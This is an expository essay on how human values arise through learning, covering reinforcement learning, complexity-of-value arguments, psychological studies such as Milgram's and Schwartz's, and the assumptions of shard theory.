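# How human values arise from learning: complexity, context and shard theory

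## Values, reward and learning: the basic concepts

Human values are the things people care about and act on, such as their children, their reputation, fair treatment, a clean kitchen or the survival of a language. Nobody is born caring about most of these, so learning must play a large part in how people come to value them. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have offered conflicting accounts of how this happens.

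Any theory of how people learn values has to explain ordinary cases like this one. A man on his way to work passes a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. He wades in at once and ruins a good pair of shoes. That evening he throws away a letter from a charity that asks for no more than the price of the shoes to help children in danger abroad. The pond example comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) recounts that his students unanimously accept an obligation to rescue the child, even if it means getting their clothes muddy and missing a class. Singer was asking a moral question about what people owe to those in need. A separate, causal question is what kind of learning would produce a man who acts this way.

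### Two senses of "value"

According to the textbook chapter *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists take values to be abstract goals that motivate people across situations. Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values is an influential example. Schwartz (2022) describes values as emotionally charged beliefs about desirable goals, which people rank by importance and use as standards for judging their own and others' actions. Honesty is a value in this sense because it matters at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a rule about how much to tip a waiter is only a norm because it applies to one specific situation.

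Shard theory, which the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, uses the word "value" differently. They define values as influences on decision-making that a context activates, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). "Context" here means every input to the decision process at a given moment, including passing thoughts and hunger as well as the person's surroundings.

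In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that human values are found both in the plans that come to mind and in people's preferences between plans. Values therefore shape which plans a person considers before he compares them. For example, someone wondering how to get his mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her to safety, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out.

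This definition is so broad that it includes many things people would not ordinarily call values. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how to distinguish values from other tendencies, such as a preference for what is easy or familiar. Pope answered that values are endorsed, both by other people and by oneself. For example, a programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript would not mind a pill that reversed this, but she wants to remain a good person.

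What needs explaining about the man at the pond depends on which sense of "value" one uses. If values are stable goals, his conduct is puzzling. Either he cares less about children's lives than he seems to, or a competing goal outweighed that concern in the evening but not in the morning. Schwartz's list can explain part of this. He defines benevolence as concern for the welfare of people one deals with often and universalism as concern for the welfare of all people, and a man can rank the first high and the second low. But the drowning child is a stranger, so benevolence alone does not fully explain the rescue. If values are contextual influences, the inconsistency is no longer puzzling. The sight of a drowning child triggers an influence that a printed envelope does not, and the remaining question is how his history tied that influence to such sights.

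The choice also affects what counts as evidence. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter for the European Social Survey, Schwartz discusses a four-item questionnaire that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the aims they would set for their country. When researchers replaced one item, fighting rising prices, with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Schwartz regards this as a flaw in the instrument and recommends avoiding items so sensitive to conditions, but a researcher interested in contextual influences would regard it as a finding.

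Still, the two senses are more similar than they seem. Schwartz himself holds that a value influences action when it is important to the person and relevant in the context. The remaining disagreement is over whether a stable ranking of values underlies the situational triggers or whether values consist mostly of the triggers.

### Reward and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal of success. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on the field, describes a learner that is not told which actions to take and must discover which ones bring the most reward. When explaining values, reward means the signal that strengthens or weakens whatever computations led to it. A reinforcement event is a single occasion on which this happens. For example, if a woman tells a friend a joke and his smile activates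 her reward circuitry, the thought that led her to tell it becomes more likely to recur.

A learner does not necessarily want reward. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward, but this is part of their statement of the reinforcement learning problem, which they warn readers to keep apart from the methods that solve it. The objective defines how to score a learner but leaves open what the learner ends up pursuing. The woman with the joke may want her friend to laugh and never think about a signal in her own brain.

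Reward usually comes after many thoughts and actions that might have caused it. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of them the reward strengthens. Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difficulty as connecting actions with their long-term consequences and telling good decisions from good luck. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses chess as an example. The player gets one result at the end of the game, but the whole sequence of moves, not just the last one, contributes to a win.

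Credit assignment matters a great deal for values. Suppose the man at the pond, as a boy, once comforted a crying classmate and a teacher praised him. The praise might have strengthened his attention to crying, his readiness to help, or his readiness to help when a teacher is looking. All three fit the episode equally well, but he would grow into a different adult depending on which one the praise strengthened.

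### The reward prediction error

A learner can do better than wait for the final outcome. It can keep a running forecast of how much reward lies ahead and correct the forecast as it goes. Reinforcement learning researchers call this forecast the "value" of a state, which is a third and purely technical use of the word. It refers to an amount of expected reward, and neither to a goal nor to an influence on decisions. A later chapter of the same textbook, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, defines the error that drives the correction:

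δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the learner's present forecast for a state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The first two terms together give a better-informed estimate than the old forecast because they include the reward actually received. The error δ is the difference between this estimate and the old forecast. The learner then shifts V(current state) by a fraction of δ, and this fraction is called the step size.

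In an example with invented numbers, a woman stands at her friend's door, and her forecast for that state is 5. The friend opens with a smile, which brings a reward of 2, and her forecast for the evening ahead is 6. With γ at 0.9, the error is 2 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 2.4. With a step size of one half, her forecast for standing at the door rises from 5 to 6.2. If the next visit goes the same way, the error is only 1.2, and it shrinks toward zero as the forecast approaches 7.4. By then she fully expects the smile, so it still brings a reward of 2 but no longer changes her forecast. If one day nobody answers and she has nothing further to look forward to, the error is −7.4. Learning under this rule depends on how far outcomes differ from the forecast, so a person can keep receiving a reward long after it has stopped shaping her.

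The rule also lets a learner correct a prediction before the final outcome is known. In the textbook's example, a driver predicts a 30-minute trip home, sits in a traffic jam for 25 minutes and now expects 25 more. She can raise her original estimate toward 50 immediately, whereas a method that relies on final outcomes would have to wait until she got home. Over many repetitions, predictions spread backward this way from the smile to the door, and from the door to the street that leads there. This is one way people can become attracted to things that never brought any reward themselves.

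### Learning by prediction

Much learning needs no reward. In self-supervised learning, a system predicts its own inputs and corrects its errors. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), a paper on AI models and brain science, explains that the system withholds part of its input and predicts it from the rest, so nobody has to supply labels. A language model learns this way when it guesses the next word of a sentence and then adjusts to the actual word. Infants may do something comparable. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes networks that predict upcoming speech from recent input, or sights from sounds, and acquire useful representations that no one specified in advance.

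Prediction of this sort can help to build a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what would follow from one's actions. *K-PWM* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives the example of a child who has broken a vase and expects a scolding. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 treated intelligence as the building of an inner substitute for reality that a creature can run before it acts. A useful world model must predict both what usually comes next and how the agent's actions would change it.

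Researchers disagree about how much of the mind comes from prediction and how much from reward. In the AXRP interview, Pope argues that self-supervised prediction supplies most of human cognition and that a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning then steers it. His example of the burning building suggests that prediction may also supply some values, because a mind that has learned what rescues look like will think of decent rescues first.

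### Cached and model-based valuation

Psychology's old law of effect holds that an action followed by reinforcement becomes more likely. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* calls this at best an incomplete account of learned choice, since animals can also choose actions for the outcomes they expect. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, put the contrast in computational terms. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an option has been, while model-based valuation works out the option's consequences step by step when the choice is made and judges them by their current value.

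An experiment with rats can show whether an animal acts on a cached value or looks ahead to the outcome. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenter then makes the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. If the rat acts on a cached value, it will keep pressing, because that value reflects how rewarding pressing has been and contains no information about the pellets. If the rat looks ahead, it will predict that pressing leads to a pellet it no longer wants, and it will press much less.

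Caching takes little computation. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares it to reading a number off a look-up table. But when circumstances change, the number stays out of date until new experience corrects it. Looking ahead adapts at once, but it requires searching through branching futures, which takes time and memory and can introduce mistakes. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate in a given situation. They identify caching with the prediction-error rule above, which they consider a compelling account of how dopamine cells behave.

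The two senses of "value" can give different answers about what a person values. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior*, a systematic review, gives the example of a smoker who decides to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease, then finds it hard to resist a packet of cigarettes when he sees it. In the stable-goal sense, he values his health, and the craving is an obstacle. In the contextual sense, his concern for his health and his craving are both values, and seeing the packet activates the craving.

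Model-based valuation is also the most direct way for a distant child to matter to the man at the pond. He has never rescued anyone overseas, so he has no stored estimate of the value of doing so and would have to picture where his money goes.

### Utility functions

Economists and philosophers also describe what people want in terms of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats a preference as a comparison between options, and enough comparisons together yield an ordering. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. If someone prefers a concert to the cinema and the cinema to a night at home, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order, and so do 300, 20 and 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, those preferences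 determine everything about the numbers except the zero point and the unit, and the agent chooses as though maximising expected utility.

Preferences are coherent if a single utility function can describe them. Someone who prefers a concert to the cinema, the cinema to staying home, and staying home to the concert has incoherent preferences, because the concert would need both a higher and a lower utility than staying home.

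A utility function describes choices. It doesn't have to correspond to anything in the chooser's head, and it doesn't imply anything about what is worth wanting. The man at the pond may well have one, since no axiom forbids him to assign higher utility to saving a near child than to saving a far one. Utility can also depend on circumstances. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes models in which the utility of water rises with thirst. Context-dependence counts against a single utility function only when choices across situations cannot fit into one ordering, however finely one describes the outcomes.

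### What, how and why

Discussions of human values often conflate three questions: what people value, how an individual comes to value it, and why the process evolved that way. People like sweet food, for example, and one girl may love her grandmother's plum cake in particular because of afternoons spent in her grandmother's kitchen. Sugar is presumably rewarding because our ancestors needed the calories. Answering the evolutionary question does not answer the other two. Natural selection favoured creatures that left descendants, yet plenty of people use contraception without feeling that it conflicts with what they want.

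Sutton and Barto make a similar distinction in computer science. Evolutionary methods try out many fixed ways of behaving and carry the most successful into the next generation, but no individual learns during its lifetime. In reinforcement learning as they study it, the individual learns while interacting with its surroundings.

Surveys such as Schwartz's mainly address what people value. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* also reports that theorists trace differences in people's values to inborn needs and temperaments and to social experience, including both experiences shared with people of the same age or occupation and experiences unique to the individual. This list is sensible, but it leaves open how these factors produce values.

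There are four competing accounts of the mechanism. According to shard theory, rewards in the man's past strengthened the thoughts that led to them. This left him with many influences on his behavior, called shards, that are active only in certain situations, and one of them responds to a child drowning in front of him but not to a letter. On the innate-drives account, inborn reactions, perhaps to a child's cry, became attached to concepts that he learned later. On accounts based on culture and prediction, he took his values from the people around him, by imitating them and by learning to predict what someone like him would do. On the last account, he has a single consistent set of preferences, or at least tends toward one, so either the rescue and the discarded letter both follow from the same ranking of outcomes, or at least one of them was a mistake that he would correct on reflection.

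## Arguments that human values are complex and depend on context

In 1973 the philosopher William Frankena drew up a list of intrinsic goods, things good for their own sake. He included life and health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, a fair distribution of goods, power, freedom, novelty and a good reputation, among many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes it as one of the most comprehensive lists anyone has suggested.

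Lists like this one support an argument that human values are complex. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument in essays from 2007 onward, mainly to show how hard it would be to give an AI system good goals. The phrase "complexity of value" covers several claims: that people have many values that do not reduce to one another, that no short description captures these values, and that leaving out even one of them could ruin the result. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, separates these claims, which each need their own evidence.

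### Whether the list reduces to one good

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself, and that everything else on Frankena's list matters because it is pleasant or leads to pleasure. They would say that people want friends because friends make them happy, and want freedom because they are miserable without it. Jeremy Bentham built his utilitarianism on this idea, adding that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure overall.

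Arbital describes a way to test such reductions. Suppose an agent cares only about people's happiness. If it can make only small changes, it may well give people more freedom, since freedom makes them a little happier. But a very powerful agent would look for the most effective means, and might keep brains in permanent bliss with no freedom. Anyone who finds this outcome terrible apparently cares about something besides happiness. The test works because it separates happiness from freedom, which usually occur together in everyday life.

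Robert Nozick's "experience machine", from 1974, rests on the same intuition. Nozick imagined a device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, and he expected most people to refuse it. But people might refuse because they prefer the life they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay, compared with 87 percent of those told that they were really prisoners. So attachment to the familiar explains part of Nozick's result, though about half the students who were told nothing still gave up a familiar life for a real one.

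John Stuart Mill gave a subtler reply in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He observed that people first want money for what it buys and then come to want it for itself, at which point having it is part of their happiness. He thought virtue worked the same way. This lets Mill say that people ultimately want only happiness, but only because he counts much of Frankena's list as part of it. His observation also matters for a theory of learning, because it describes means becoming ends. The prediction-error rule allows for something similar, since it raises a learner's forecasts for whatever regularly comes before a reward.

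A hedonist can also accept that people want many things but insist that they are wrong about what is good. This ethical position may be correct, but an account of learning still has to explain the many things people actually want.

### Whether values have a short description

A long list can have a short description. The first million digits of π look patternless, but a program of a few lines can print them all. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest complete description of something its Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The digits of π have a low K, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because no description is much shorter than the record of the tosses. Human values might be like the digits of π, which look complex but follow from a simple rule.

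The best-known argument against this is Yudkowsky's example of a burning building, which Pope used in his interview. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a man in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in the building. The man has an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes any outcome he specifies more likely but does not understand what he wants. He uses a photograph to identify his mother and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

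Each attempted fix reveals something else he cares about. He wants his mother alive, unburned, not traumatised, and able to see her family afterwards. He would accept the family dog's death to save her, but would prefer that the dog live. Yudkowsky concludes that a complete description of all the judgments a person would make is finite but large.

The story shows that one short description and a few obvious repairs fail, but it can't show that every short description fails, so Arbital adds a counting argument. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256 to the power of 1,000 strings of 1,000 bytes. Far fewer strings are at most 990 bytes long, and each can describe only one longer string. So fewer than one in a trillion trillion of the 1,000-byte strings has a description even ten bytes shorter.

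This is correct for strings picked at random, but nobody has shown that human values resemble a random string. Tables of the planets' positions also look long and irregular, yet Newton's laws compress them greatly. Arbital acknowledges that no single demonstration rules out every simple theory of value. The stronger evidence is that people keep proposing simple theories that leave out things that matter. For example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce all human value to getting better at compressing sensory information.

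Arbital also contrasts values with factual reasoning, which seems to have a simple core of preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. This may be why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later work out general relativity. If values have no such core, a person who has learned to treat her family well cannot deduce from that alone how to treat strangers, animals or future generations, and would need further information about each.

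Estimates of the actual length are very rough. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes. The post bases the low figure, roughly the content of twenty thick books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, partly on how many books would teach someone to be a decent parent or zookeeper. It bases the high figure on a large library of medicine, ergonomics, sociology and similar subjects. But much of what these books contain is about how to keep people alive and well, not what people value, so even the low figure is a guess about how much a helper would need to know.

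One argument that human values are simple comes from *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, which claims that evolution compressed human motivation into a few narrow channels so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. Even if it did, what determines the signals in those channels may still be complex. Similarly, a film critic's star rating is a single number, but predicting which films will get five stars requires much of what the critic knows about films.

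### How a simple process can produce complex values

Complex values don't need a complex origin. In Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, the starting point is natural selection, which favours genes according to one criterion, the number of copies they leave. Early brains could not represent anything as abstract as genetic success. Creatures survived if they found rewarding whatever usually went along with it, such as fatty food, sex, allies and useful discoveries. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get these things. The essay describes the result as "a thousand shards of desire". (These shards are evolved desires, whereas shard theory uses the word for influences that a person learns.)

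Learning within one lifetime can add complexity in the same way. The following bound shows how:

K(values) ≤ K(innate machinery) + K(experience) + constant

One way to describe an adult's values is to combine three things: a full description of the newborn's innate machinery, including how it learns; a full record of everything that later affects it, including chance events inside the brain; and an instruction to run the machinery on the record and read off the values. The constant is the length of this instruction. The shortest description of the values may be much shorter than this one, but it cannot be longer.

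Experience has its own term, so a short description of the innate machinery does not imply a short description of the values. The prediction-error rule fits on one line. Suppose a girl who learns by this rule gets to know 500 people, and each gives her a different average amount of reward. She ends up with 500 different forecasts. The rule alone does not determine any of them, and the last could not be worked out from the other 499. Another girl with identical machinery in another town would end up with a different set of forecasts.

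A lifetime of experience could supply enough information for human values to be detailed. A person who took in only one independent bit per waking second would receive about 1.7 billion bits, or roughly 200 megabytes, over 80 years at 16 waking hours a day. Nobody knows how much of this information affects what people value. Most of it may have no effect, and different experiences often lead to the same result, as when children from very different homes all come to dislike being cheated. The total is therefore an upper limit on what experience could contribute at that rate, and it does not show that human values are in fact complex.

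The length of a description also depends on how much computing one allows. Arbital notes that a tiny program might in principle pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. In that sense even very intricate values could have a short description, but nobody could use it. The claim that values are complex is more useful when it refers to descriptions that someone could work with.

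Complexity alone therefore does not favour any one account of how values arise. It could come from many innate drives, from a few drives combined with a long history of rewards, or from a culture that passes on thousands of customs. How much information the genome can hold matters because these accounts differ over which term of the bound accounts for the complexity.

### Whether losing one value ruins everything

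The claim that value is fragile is much stronger than the claim that it is complex. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has almost all human values but no dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants to feel that it is making discoveries or helping friends but does not care whether it really is. A third makes real discoveries but does not value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right does not reach someone 90 percent similar to your friend.

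The phone number analogy is weak because the digits have nothing to do with the personality of whoever answers. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* points out that with practical knowledge about people's welfare, the harm depends on the error. A doctor who believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds is deadly, while one who is wrong about a minor side effect is usually not. The post also describes a scenario in which humans raise the orphans of an extinct alien species using the aliens' own books on parenting. The humans would make mistakes, but the children would complain, and the humans could learn from the complaints. It seems unlikely that they would need to get 99.99 percent of alien values right to succeed.

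*Value is Fragile* is more cautious than the phone analogy, claiming only that some single omissions would destroy everything of value. That is plausible for an omission as large as conscious experience, but thousands of other omissions could still be minor. All the examples involve a mind powerful enough to reshape the whole future around its own goals. A man who never gets bored would do little harm, because other people's values and his own limits restrain him. Fragility may therefore matter a great deal for AI, but it explains little about how people acquire their values.

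### Representing values and caring about them

Large language models are a partial test of the complexity argument, because they learn from human writing rather than from a hand-written list of values. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. It could also state its judgments openly when asked, so people might use its answers as a workable "human value function". If so, Barnett argued, the complexity of values mainly shows that an AI system has to learn them, because nobody could write them all down. More capable models have since replaced GPT-4, which strengthens this part of his case.

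The usual reply is that representing values is different from caring about them. In a May 2024 note on his original essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay concerned how much information a system needs to want the right things, and that he had never claimed a superintelligence could not understand human values. Barnett accepts the distinction and does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anything. But he argues that MIRI researchers had also described specifying human values as a serious difficulty in its own right, and that this difficulty now looks smaller. Critics answer that judgments that are sensible on everyday moral questions may become unreliable once a powerful system searches for whatever outcome scores highest.

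People, too, can understand a value without holding it. A confidence trickster may understand what a lonely widow hopes for without wishing her well, and a biologist can understand what natural selection favours without wanting as many children as possible. An account of how people learn values must therefore explain both how a father comes to know what is good for his daughter and why this knowledge moves him to act. Learning by prediction could plausibly supply the knowledge, but one of the main disagreements between the competing accounts is whether it could also supply the motivation.

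### Obedience and its conditions

Experiments can test how strongly people act on what they care about. Muehlhauser and Helm, among others, cite psychology and neuroeconomics as evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s remain the most famous example. Milgram recruited men from around New Haven for what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give another participant, the "learner", an electric shock after every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and going up in 15-volt steps to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram counted a man as obedient if he went up to 450 volts. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974) he reported results for many versions of the experiment, most with 40 people each.

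| Version of the experiment | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant does a related task | 92.5% |
| Learner in another room, heard only pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner's spoken protests audible | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant must force the learner's hand onto a plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 21% |
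| Two fellow participants, both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level himself | 2.5% |

The result in the bottom row makes it unlikely that many of these men simply wanted to hurt someone. They seem to have cared about both the learner's pain and doing what the experimenter expected, and the setting affected which concern they acted on. But each version used different people, so the percentages do not directly show that any one man would have acted differently in another version. The setting also did not decide everything, since 35 percent of the men refused in the version with 65 percent obedience.

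Some participants also doubted that the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Gina Perry and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed unpublished data and found that men who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to disobey. This suggests the well-known obedience rates overstate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger.

Ethical rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the basic version, 70 percent of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent at that point in Milgram's. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues, also used a shortened procedure, and 90 percent of the 80 participants in Poland completed it. These studies confirm that most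 people obey at first, but they are much weaker evidence for the large differences between conditions. Burger tested one such difference by having an actor refuse to continue, and 63 percent of participants were still willing to go on. His single refuser had far less effect than Milgram's two, though the procedures were not identical.

### Preferences that change with the question

Preferences can depend on how someone asks about them, even when nothing else changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, both bets were worth about $3.95. The safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the riskier one offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing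 $2.

The students chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. A likely explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They suspected that the students had too little at stake, so they offered real money, but the reversals persisted.

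A student who prefers the safer bet to the riskier one but prices it lower does not have one settled ranking of the two. At least one of the answers must depend partly on how the question is asked. However, the bets are unfamiliar and nearly equal in worth, so small influences can change which one the student favors. Nobody has shown that a mother who prefers her child's survival to a new car would reverse that preference when asked for a price. Broader measurements are needed to determine how inconsistent people's choices are in general.

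### Numbers of victims and distance

People often don't value saving lives in proportion to the number saved, as they would if they valued each life equally. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migratory birds dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People apparently responded to the thought of an oil-soaked bird and largely ignored the number. This result is extreme, however. Richard Carson (1997) reviewed such surveys and found that in most tests people would pay more for larger benefits.

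A related effect appears when people value human lives. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked participants how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease the institute worked on killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000, about eleven times as many, when it killed 290,000. Participants seem to have cared about the share of victims saved as well as the number.

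The well-known finding that people give more to help one identified person than to help many described by statistics has held up less well. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave people $5 for completing a survey and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger. Those who read about one named girl, Rokia, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000 participants in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) had already found an average correlation of only 0.05 across studies. The effect may be real in some settings, but it is poor evidence that context has large effects in general.

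Research on distance comes closest to the case of the man at the pond. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Joshua Greene describes experiments by his student Jay Musen about a typhoon in a poor country. When participants imagined being there in person, 68 percent said they had an obligation to help, compared with 34 percent when they imagined sitting at home while a friend there showed them the same scene by live video. These figures measure moral judgments, not actual giving. But Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann found in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013) that distance itself made no reliable difference once they held constant other factors that usually go with it, such as how directly a person learns of the need.

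So the man may not care about distance at all. The drowning child is visible, nobody else is there to help, and he can be sure that wading in will work. None of this is true when he reads the charity's letter. Under shard theory, his response would come from past rewards for helping in situations with these features.

### Why people's values are also stable

Schwartz's research, which treats values as stable goals, counts against the view that values depend on context. The ten values in his theory are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, people who rate power highly tend to give less weight to universalism, because seeking control over others often conflicts with concern for everyone's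 welfare.

There is good evidence that people's values are stable. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years. People who gave a value more weight than others did at the start generally still did so at the end. Priorities are also similar across countries. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared samples from more than 50 nations and found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked near the top and power near the bottom. Both results would be unlikely if values were only momentary reactions.

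One limitation of questionnaires is that people may answer them in much the same context each time, even three years apart, so their answers may be more stable than their conduct. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz found that values such as tradition and stimulation were closely related to how people behaved, while benevolence and security were only weakly related.

Even so, people's behavior can vary widely between situations while the differences between people stay stable, partly because a situation can affect everyone in the same direction. Suppose Anna has a 90 percent chance of helping a stranger on a quiet morning and Ben has a 70 percent chance. When both are late for a train, her chance falls to 30 percent and his to 10 percent. Each person's chance drops by 60 points, but Anna is still more likely to help than Ben in both situations.

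Averaging is another reason. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal in different settings. A child's honesty in one test predicted honesty in another only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.23. But if r is the correlation between single situations, the expected correlation between two averages, each taken over k comparable situations, is:

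kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If behaviour in one situation correlates with behaviour in another at r = 0.23, averages over 10 situations correlate at about 0.75, and averages over 50 at about 0.94. This is because averaging largely cancels out the influences peculiar to each situation and leaves what the situations have in common. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, William Fleeson (2001) asked people to report their behaviour several times a day and found this pattern. Each person's behaviour varied greatly from hour to hour, but their averages over different sets of days were very similar.

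A stable average can have different causes. Anna might have a general concern for others that situations strengthen or weaken, as Schwartz's definition suggests. Or she might have many separate triggers for helping, and her average stays steady because she meets much the same mix of situations every month. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright (1994), in *Intraindividual Stability in the Organization and Patterning of Behavior*, found some support for stable triggers by observing children at a summer camp. Two children could have the same average level of aggression, but one might regularly become aggressive when an adult warned him and not when other children teased him, while the other showed the reverse.

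## Shard theory: values as situational influences built by reward

According to shard theory, a boy at the summer camp reacts aggressively to adults' warnings but not to teasing because of what followed his earlier outbursts in each situation. Pope and Turner extend this kind of explanation to everything people care about. In *Shard Theory*, a series of twelve essays on LessWrong, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the theory and what they think it implies for AI. Pope and Turner together wrote the essay on human values.

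The main claim of shard theory is that the genome only has to supply some crude reward circuits and a brain that learns, and that a person's values then develop from their experiences.

### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning, starts out close to random at the local level. Genes determine the general layout, including which regions exist and how they connect, but learning sets most of the fine wiring. In the AXRP interview, Pope adds that this wiring has some structure at birth, but that the structure carries little information about behaviour. He allows for exceptions, such as the circuits that keep the heart beating, the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, and an infant's tendency to look at faces.

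Shard theory also assumes that the brain learns by prediction. The brain constantly predicts what will happen next, including what the eyes will see a second from now and whether the body is about to fall ill. It builds its world model by correcting these predictions.

Finally, Pope and Turner assume that the brain does reinforcement learning and that simple inborn circuits supply the reward, for example in response to sugar on the tongue. They suspect that the basic form of credit assignment is crude and that people learn to do it better as they grow up.

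Pope relies heavily on the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes for evidence. Byrnes defends a similar picture of the brain in a series of fifteen essays. Another argument is that people value things that did not exist when the human brain evolved. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay assessing the theory one claim at a time, gives as examples photographs of one's past and regional traditions. Turner also argues that the genome could not refer to such learned concepts even if doing so would help survival.

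Pope's other evidence comes from comparing brains with artificial neural networks. Researchers give people and a language model the same text, record the people's brain activity, and try to predict it from weighted sums of the activity inside the model. Pope reports that these predictions are much more accurate with a trained model than with an untrained one, and in some studies about as accurate as the noise in the recordings allows. In one study, the match with brain activity improved when the researchers trained the model to predict several words ahead, which Pope thinks is closer to what the brain does.

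These results are only indirect evidence for the assumption that brains learn by prediction. Any system that understands English has to keep track of topics, grammar and word meanings, so two systems could end up with similar representations even if they learned in different ways. The results also concern language, so they provide little evidence about how reward shapes values.

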